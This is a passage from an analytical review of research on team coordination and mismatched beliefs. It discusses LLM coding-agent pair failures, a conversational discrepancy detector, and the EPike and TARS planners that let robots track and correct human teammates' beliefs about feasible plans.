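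The other four are weaker evidence. Two began when teammates failed to detect that helicopters had crashed or been shot down, which is primarily a failure of perception. One began with orders that left out the scout, and one with an inference that nobody made. Even if the whole company had mutually believed that it had no scout, someone would still have had to take over the job. STEAM, the system Tambe built in response, therefore includes monitoring and replanning as well as rules for establishing mutual belief. Its roughly 300 general teamwork rules replaced the practice of adding a special rule after each breakdown. Tambe chose the nine cases to illustrate the problem, so we can't use them to estimate how common each cause is.

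Lack of skill could also explain the coding agents' failures. GPT-5 failed 337 tasks when it worked alone and 469 in pairs. The net increase of 132 is about 28 percent of the pairs' failures, so many of the tasks that pairs failed may have been too hard for the model. Khatua and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by counting a failure as a coordination failure only if the conversation contained evidence of one, and otherwise attributing it to the code. This rule is sensible, but a pair can misunderstand each other and also write code that would have failed anyway.

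The increase of 132 doesn't isolate the effect of missing knowledge either. An agent working alone has both sets of instructions, sees all of its own work and has nothing to merge, and the pairs lost all three advantages at once. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) includes a condition designed to separate these effects, in which each agent also receives its partner's instructions word for word. The researchers expected this to help. If pairs did much better than with messages alone, missing information would be the more likely cause, but if they did no better, the problem would be how they used the information.

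*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for a single failure because its causes can interact. That seems wise, but the study examined only conversations that ended in a wrong answer. Without conversations that ended in a right answer, we can't tell how often teams make the same mistakes and recover.

The evidence indicates that a lack of common knowledge explains only some team failures. In these, one member has information that another lacks but would have used. Many other failures would have happened even if the information had arrived, because the recipient ignored it, couldn't do the work or had no one to take over.

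### Catching a mismatch in conversation

People often repair mismatches in passing. Klein and colleagues describe two anaesthetists during brain surgery. While the senior anaesthetist was out of the room, the patient's heart rate fell, and the resident's treatment then pushed it too high. The senior anaesthetist came back, looked at the monitors and remarked on the fast heartbeat. The resident answered that it was better than a slow one. From that reply, the senior anaesthetist understood what had happened, and the two could look for the cause together.

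Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, tried to find mismatches in conversation systematically. They recorded 20 pairs of people playing a video game in which both stood on the same tower. The "Spotter" had written descriptions of the targets but couldn't see far. The "Photographer" had powerful binoculars but depended on the Spotter to say what to look for. Each pair played four levels of eight minutes. A language model then worked through the corrected transcripts, updating a record of what each person believed and marking discrepancies of four types:

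- **Contradiction:** one partner believes something that the other denies, for example that juice can go in a mug.
- **Omission:** one partner's picture lacks something the other knows, such as the glass being out of reach.
- **False belief:** a partner believes something that is known to be wrong, such as that an empty carton is full.
- **Unsupported belief:** nothing available confirms or refutes what a partner believes.

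The program found 1,447 discrepancies, between 44 and 176 per team. Most were omissions, which is unsurprising because the game gives the partners different information. False and unsupported beliefs were rare.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz then predicted how many discrepancies each team would have in the last level by averaging its counts from the first three. The predictions correlated with the actual counts (r = .56, p = .01), and most were within five of the right number. They acknowledge that this may mean only that some teams have more discrepancies than others throughout. Such a forecast could identify a team that needs help, but a robot couldn't use it to work out what its human teammate believes at a given moment, for example that any cup will do.

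The detector's accuracy is also unclear. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz say it matches human annotators, but they give no error rate. As a check, they compared two teams' scores in finding targets. The team with fewer discrepancies scored 8 points out of 19, and the other scored 5. They describe this as a strong correlation, but two teams are too few to establish one.

Even a robot that detected discrepancies perfectly would have to choose which ones to raise. The count averages more than two a minute, so a robot that raised them all would be talking almost constantly. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz propose, but haven't tested, setting priorities by situation. They would prioritize contradictions when partners must act together immediately, false beliefs when action is already under way, and omissions when the consequences can't be undone. By that rule, a robot in a kitchen where nobody puts anything back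 should pay particular attention to what the human hasn't heard.

People rarely mention what they take for granted. A human who thinks any cup will do has no reason to mention cups, and may say only "I'll get the juice". If the mug is already on the counter, the robot can detect the misunderstanding from that sentence alone, provided it allows that the human's list of plans may differ from its own.

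## Robots that reason about their teammates' beliefs about plans

To account for a teammate whose beliefs about feasible plans differ from its own, a robot must keep more than one list of constraints. Zhang and Williams built EPike (Epistemic Pike) to do this. Like Pike, it rules out plans as the team acts, but it repeats the deduction using its estimate of the constraints the human believes apply. The robot can then predict what the human will do next and decide whether to speak before the human acts.

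### Worlds made of constraints

Logicians call the situations that an agent ranks by plausibility possible worlds, and the agent believes whatever holds in all the top-ranked ones. In EPike each world is a knowledge base, a list of constraints from which a solver program can work out what follows. Three kinds of statement describe a world:

- **in(c)**: the constraint c is on the list.
- **entailed(c)**: c follows from the list, whether or not anyone wrote it there.
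- **sat(c)**: c is still possible given the list. The formal definition is ¬entailed(¬c).

Suppose a list contains C1 and the robot has just fetched the mug. Coffee is then entailed, although "coffee" isn't on the list, and juice is no longer satisfiable. EPike only explains which constraints are or aren't on a list, so the robot would say "coffee goes in the mug" and not "you can't have juice any more". Zhang and Williams reason that the consequence usually needs explaining, and the constraint explains it.

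In the case where the human thinks any cup will do, two worlds are enough:

w₁ {C1} —H→ w₂ { }

C1 is on the list in w₁, which is the actual world, and missing in w₂. (Both lists also contain the rules that link actions to choices, such as e_mug → mug.) The arrow labelled H means that the human finds w₂ more plausible than w₁, without ruling w₁ out. There is no arrow for the robot, so in each world the robot considers only that world possible. We can now read off who believes what:

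1. In w₁ the robot considers only w₁, so it believes C1.
2. The human ranks w₂ first, so the human doesn't believe C1.
3. The second statement is true in w₁, the only world the robot considers, so the robot believes that the human doesn't believe C1.
4. In w₂ the robot considers only w₂. The human takes w₂ to be the actual world, and so thinks that the robot, too, believes any cup will do.

The model also represents how people would change their minds. B_H^ψ φ means that the human believes φ given ψ. This is true when φ holds in the most plausible of the worlds where ψ is true. In the two-world model, the human believes C1 given that the robot believes it, because w₁ is the only world where the robot believes C1.

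### How acting and talking change the model

Every action in EPike has a precondition, and some actions also add a constraint to every world. Both partners see each action, so both learn that its precondition was true and can drop any world where it was false.

| Action by agent a | Precondition | Added to every world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry out a physical action e | a believes e is still possible | e |
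| Announce an intent c | a believes c is still possible | c |
| Explain a belief φ | a believes φ | nothing |

The robot picks up the mug, which adds e_mug to both worlds. The drink must now be coffee in w₁ but is still open in w₂. The human meets the precondition for taking the juice, because juice is possible in the world they find most plausible. If they take it, adding e_juice leaves w₁ with no feasible plan but finishes the drink in w₂. The robot then believes the task has failed, while the human believes it has succeeded.

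EPike handles ordering rules in the same way. If the container has to come first and the human starts by taking the coffee, the program adds

e_coffee ∧ ¬(mug ∧ coffee) ∧ ¬(glass ∧ coffee)

The last two terms rule out both ways of serving coffee, because each needed a container beforehand. No feasible plan survives.

**Announcing an intent.** If the robot says "let's have coffee", coffee goes on the list in both worlds. The human still doesn't know C1 and thinks the glass would do, but this is harmless here because the robot fetches the container. The false belief remains for the next drink. In the model, the human goes along with the announcement, but a real person who wanted juice might object.

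When the robot explains C1, it announces that it believes C1. The robot doesn't believe C1 in w₂, so the human rules out w₂ and is left with w₁. Robots running EPike can't lie, because they have to believe whatever they explain.

The human doesn't have to agree, though. Modeling a human who distrusts the robot requires a third world, in which C1 doesn't apply but the robot mistakenly believes it does. The explanation doesn't rule out this world, and if the human finds it more plausible than w₁, they conclude that the robot is wrong about the rule. EPike can predict this reaction but has no way to argue that C1 applies.

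Asking the human a question helps when the robot finds several worlds equally plausible and the human's answer would differ between them. Both partners hear the answer, so the human also knows what the robot has learned.

### Looking ahead from both sides

EPike reacts each time somebody acts or speaks. After updating its worlds, it goes through four steps:

1. If it believes that no feasible plan remains, it explains the failure, unless it believes the human already knows.
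2. If it can't tell whether the task has failed, it looks for a question that would settle this.
3. If it believes that the task has succeeded, it says so, again unless the human knows. A partner who doesn't know might carry on and spoil the result.
4. Otherwise it searches for the best next move, which can be a physical action, an explanation, a question, an announcement of intent, or waiting.

EPike uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. A continuation scores 1 if the team succeeds or gets through three physical actions without failing, and 0 if the team fails. Talking and waiting don't count towards the three.

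To predict the human's action, the program switches to the human's point of view. In the worlds the human finds most plausible, it scores each action the human could take. It assumes the human picks the highest-scoring action, choosing at random if there is a tie. It then scores the same actions in the world the robot believes in. With the mug already on the counter, coffee and juice both score 1 from the human's point of view, so the human is equally likely to take either. From the robot's point of view, they score 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. These switches can be nested, because the human's view of an action depends on what the human expects the robot to do afterwards.

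EPike averages a move's score over what the human may do, but it is more cautious about the robot's own uncertainty. If several worlds are equally plausible to the robot, the move gets the lowest score it has in any of them.

The program penalizes talking by multiplying a move's score by 0.9 for an explanation or a question and by 0.85 for an announcement of intent. Physical actions and waiting carry no penalty. Zhang and Williams chose these values and say that other applications may need different ones. A silent action with a risk r of failure scores 1 − r, so with a factor of 0.9 the robot will accept up to a 10 percent risk of failure to avoid giving one explanation.

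A move scores 0 if it would surprise the human, meaning that it would force them to give up the world they found most plausible. Suppose the mug is clean, but the human thinks that it is dirty and that the robot knows it is dirty. A robot running EPike must therefore say that the mug is usable before fetching it. This seems stricter than necessary, since a person who sees the robot bring a clean mug will usually understand.

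Finally, either partner may act at any moment, so the program has to allow for who gets there first. If P_a is the probability that agent a waits, and E_a is the expected score of a's next move (with waiting counted as 0), a position is worth

(1 − ∏ P_a) × (Σ E_a / Σ (1 − P_a))

The first part is the probability that at least one partner acts. The second is the average result, weighted by how likely each partner is to act first. If both are certain to wait, the position has a value of zero.

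### The three drinks

Zhang and Williams use three versions of the drink task to show what a robot should be able to do. They describe the sensible responses in words, and we can apply the scoring rules to see which response EPike would select.

If the human thinks any cup will do, the robot can wait for the human to take a drink and then fetch the container that fits. It can also explain C1, or announce that the drink will be coffee and fetch the mug. Or it can fetch the mug straight away and hope to explain C1 before the human reaches for a drink.

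The last option is the hardest to score. Once the mug is on the counter, the robot's best move is to explain, which is worth 0.9. The human's next move is worth 0.5, as before. Neither of them has a reason to wait, so the position is worth

(1 − 0) × (0.5 + 0.9) / (1 + 1) = 0.7

The other scores follow directly from the penalties, because the team always succeeds afterwards.

| Robot's first move | Any order allowed | Container must come first |
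| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for the human | 1 | 0 |
| Explain C1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Announce coffee | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fetch the mug at once | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the order is free, the robot waits, because the human can take either drink and the robot can still match it. If the container has to come first, the robot explains, because the human has nothing to do and waiting is worthless. Announcing an intent scores slightly less than explaining in both columns. It would score more if the human were missing two relevant constraints instead of one, because the scores for two explanations multiply to 0.81, which is less than the 0.85 for announcing an intent.

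Waiting gets a perfect score because EPike predicts that the human will go ahead. It assumes that anyone who can see a physical action that is certain to succeed will act. But a human who is used to robots that fetch the container first may wait.

**The human has made a choice that the robot doesn't know.** This human knows C1 and wants either coffee or juice. The model represents the private decision as an extra constraint on the human's own list, and the robot finds "coffee" and "juice" equally plausible. If the robot fetches the mug, the program has to assume the worse case, in which the human wanted juice. Waiting reveals the choice without lowering the score. If the container must come first, the robot should ask, which lowers the score by a tenth.

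EPike would not ask whether the human knows C1. If it asked and the answer was no, it would then have to explain, for a worst-case score of 0.81, whereas explaining at once scores 0.9.

The human has taken the juice, and the robot can't reach the glass. The robot's list now contains C1, ¬glass and e_juice. The juice requires the glass, which contradicts ¬glass, so the robot believes that the task has failed. The human's list lacks ¬glass, so the human believes the task is going well. EPike therefore explains that the glass is out of reach. This explanation rules out the world the human believed in, and no plan is feasible in the one that remains, so the human learns both that the task has failed and why.

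A person in that kitchen would probably just get the glass down. EPike can't propose this, because the plan library assigns each action to one agent and only the robot fetches containers. Zhang and Williams discuss an alternative by Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, whose robot can either correct a person's false belief or change the world to make the belief true. However, its explanations are about states, not plans.

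If the robot moves first instead, the scoring rules imply that it should fetch the mug without saying anything, since a human who knows C1 will take the coffee and the score is 1. The search values only the current task, so mentioning the shelf adds nothing to the score. EPike therefore does not prevent the human from mistaking the limit for a choice and starting with the juice the next morning.

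The rankings also can't represent degrees of doubt. Suppose a robot is 60 percent sure the human knows C1, in a kitchen where the container comes first. If it ranks "knows" and "doesn't know" as equally plausible, the worst-case rule makes it explain. If it ranks "knows" even slightly higher, it ignores the other possibility when choosing its move and silently fetches the mug. A robot that was 95 percent sure would have the same two options. If an ignorant human picks at random, the risk of staying silent is 20 percent for the robot that is 60 percent sure, so by EPike's own penalty it should explain. For the robot that is 95 percent sure, the risk is only 2.5 percent, and it should keep quiet.

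### What the simulations found

Zhang and Williams tested EPike by having two copies of it do a task together and comparing them with two copies of their own version of Pike. This version differs from EPike only in assuming that everybody believes what it believes, and it lacks the original Pike's scheduling. It is therefore a good control for the value of tracking a partner's beliefs, but less useful for judging how EPike compares with the full Pike or with other programs that reason about nested beliefs.

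The four kinds of task were variations of the drink example, word puzzles, search and rescue, and randomly generated sequences of actions. For the first three, the researchers wrote the test cases by hand and ran each program 20 times on each case, without a time limit. The random tasks varied in size and in the number of constraints the partners disagreed about, from zero to three. For each combination, the researchers generated ten cases and ran each program twice on each case, under several search time limits. The search also stopped if it reached 1,000 rounds.

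EPike failed less often than Pike at every time limit. Its success rate rose with more time, especially on the larger tasks, and overtook Pike's once the limit was long enough. The hand-written cases showed the same pattern.

The success rate is a better measure than the failure rate, because a team can also stall, which counts as neither. A robot that never moved would have a perfect failure rate. EPike's lead in success rate depends on having time to compute. Zhang and Williams describe the program as conservative. When it doesn't succeed, it has mostly not found a good action yet, whereas Pike tends to rush into a wrong one. In a kitchen where nobody puts anything back, stalling is clearly better than a wrong action, since somebody can still make the drink correctly. For a team looking for injured people, a long stall may be as bad as a mistake.

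They give three reasons why EPike stalls:

- The time limit stops the search before it has found a feasible next step.
- EPike believes that the team will fail whatever it does, for instance because the partner wouldn't trust its explanation.
- EPike wrongly expects its partner to act.

A faster computer would help only with the first case. In the second, EPike may well be right that it can't save the task on its own, but it still leaves its partner waiting without knowing this. The third comes from an error in EPike's model of its partner, which more computing time won't correct.

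To measure speed, the researchers fixed the search at 500 rounds and timed each decision. Runtime grew with the size of the task and depended heavily on how many constraints the partners disagreed about. One likely reason is that each disputed constraint may or may not be on the list, so three of them allow up to eight different lists, or worlds, and the solver has to check plans against each. The program saves some time by reusing earlier solver results and by skipping communication when a physical action already scores higher than any message could. Pike was always faster, though only slightly when the partners agreed on everything.

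EPike adds little overhead when the robot and its partner share a view of the task. The overhead is greatest when their views differ widely, which is also when the robot most needs the program.

No people took part in the tests, and the choice of partner favours EPike. EPike assumes that its partner chooses much as it would, and in these tests the partner was another EPike. It would mispredict a person who knows C1 but takes juice out of habit. The partner also explained constraints unprompted whenever that seemed worthwhile, which gave each team two chances to catch a misunderstanding, whereas a person might have said nothing. The comparison with Pike is still fair in this respect, because both programs worked with copies of themselves. It supports the narrower conclusion that tracking nested beliefs prevents failures when a partner behaves as modelled.

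### What EPike needs to know beforehand

EPike handles two agents, although Zhang and Williams see no theoretical barrier to more. It also relies on both agents seeing every action, and they name partly hidden actions as the natural next step. The partners can disagree only about constraints, not about the order of actions, so EPike can't represent a human who wrongly thinks that the coffee may come before the mug.

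The most demanding requirement is the starting model. Before the task begins, someone has to supply the possible worlds and each agent's plausibility ranking of them, including what the human believes about the robot's beliefs. The true world has to be among them, though the robot needn't rank it first. For example, the robot may start out believing that the human knows C1. If the human then does something that is possible only in a less plausible world where they don't know C1, the robot can switch to that world, provided the model includes it.

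Working with constraints makes this easier than it sounds. C1 may be missing from the human's list because they never read the note on the fridge, or because they think it was for last week's party, and w₂ covers both cases. Constraints that a human might add are harder to anticipate. For example, a programmer is unlikely to have thought that someone might believe the mug is reserved for a guest.

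Programs that infer beliefs from behaviour have a related problem. ToMCAT, the program Soares and colleagues used to look for the player with the odd legend, was given both legends in advance. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns on a construction task, each with a private target view of the finished structure. The robot updates its estimate of the human's target by Bayes' rule, which requires a model of how a human with each possible target would behave.

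### TARS, a coordinator that estimates risk

In the thesis that followed, Zhang dropped the assumption that everybody sees everything. The thesis presents TARS, which watches the team from outside and steps in when the team seems likely to fail. Zhang, Williams and three colleagues also presented TARS at a robotics conference in 2024.

The coordinator can't observe what its teammates believe, so it assigns probabilities to the possibilities and updates these as people act. Engineers call the underlying problem a chance-constrained POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a planning problem in which the planner sees only indirect evidence of the state it cares about. Here that state is the team's mental state, meaning what each member believes about the plans and about the other members. "Chance-constrained" means that the planner looks for the cheapest course of action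 that keeps the probability of failure at or below a limit Δ:

minimise expected cost, subject to P(failure) ≤ Δ

Zhang frames the decision to intervene in this way, so that TARS speaks up only when the team's risk of failure exceeds the limit.

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from EPike's rankings. The robot has fetched the mug, and the coordinator estimates a 30 percent chance that the human doesn't know C1. A human who doesn't know C1 picks a drink at random, so the risk of juice in the mug is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 percent. This is below the limit of 20 percent, so the coordinator sends no message.

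Then the human opens the fridge. Somebody who knows C1 and is making coffee might do this one time in ten, to get milk. Somebody who doesn't know C1 does it whenever they have picked juice, which is half the time. The probability that the human doesn't know the rule is now

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.68

A human who doesn't know the rule and has opened the fridge is going to get the juice, so the risk of failure is also about 68 percent. The coordinator should speak before the human takes out the carton. With a risk limit of 10 percent, it would have spoken at the start, which is unnecessary in most cases because the human usually knows the rule.

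According to MIT AeroAstro, TARS can correct what teammates believe about each other, tell them what to do, or ask them questions. In a search for injured people, it might report that somebody has already entered a room, so that teammates don't search it twice, or that nobody is covering an area, so that they don't miss it. EPike's assumptions rule out such duplicated or missed work.

Zhang tested both programs in VirtualHome, a simulated household, and in other computational tests, and reports that both were effective. MIT AeroAstro describes a 3D simulation of the drink task, in which a robot controlled by EPike had to fetch a container that matched the drink the human had chosen. The robot was sometimes wrong about its partner or the task. TARS consistently intervened by sending the robot messages about what the human intended, and the robot then fetched the right container.

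This is encouraging because EPike can't handle this case alone. A robot that is confident in a false belief about its partner has no reason to ask. But in this test the coordinator corrected a machine, which updates its model as soon as it receives a message. A person may miss the message, doubt it or resent the interruption. Seo and colleagues later tested a coach called Socratic with people, and many of them acted on its advice. However, Socratic tracks only what each member intends, not which plans each member thinks are feasible. If Rob believed that one of the boxes had to stay behind, Socratic could detect that he wasn't heading for it, but only a coordinator like TARS could consider the reason.

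TARS, like EPike, works from a given set of candidate beliefs. It assigns probabilities only to those candidates, so it cannot account for a belief that nobody listed. The MIT group hopes to use machine learning to generate new hypotheses while the team works. It also wants richer descriptions of plans and less computation. Adding hypotheses conflicts with reducing computation, because each one gives TARS another set of beliefs to simulate.
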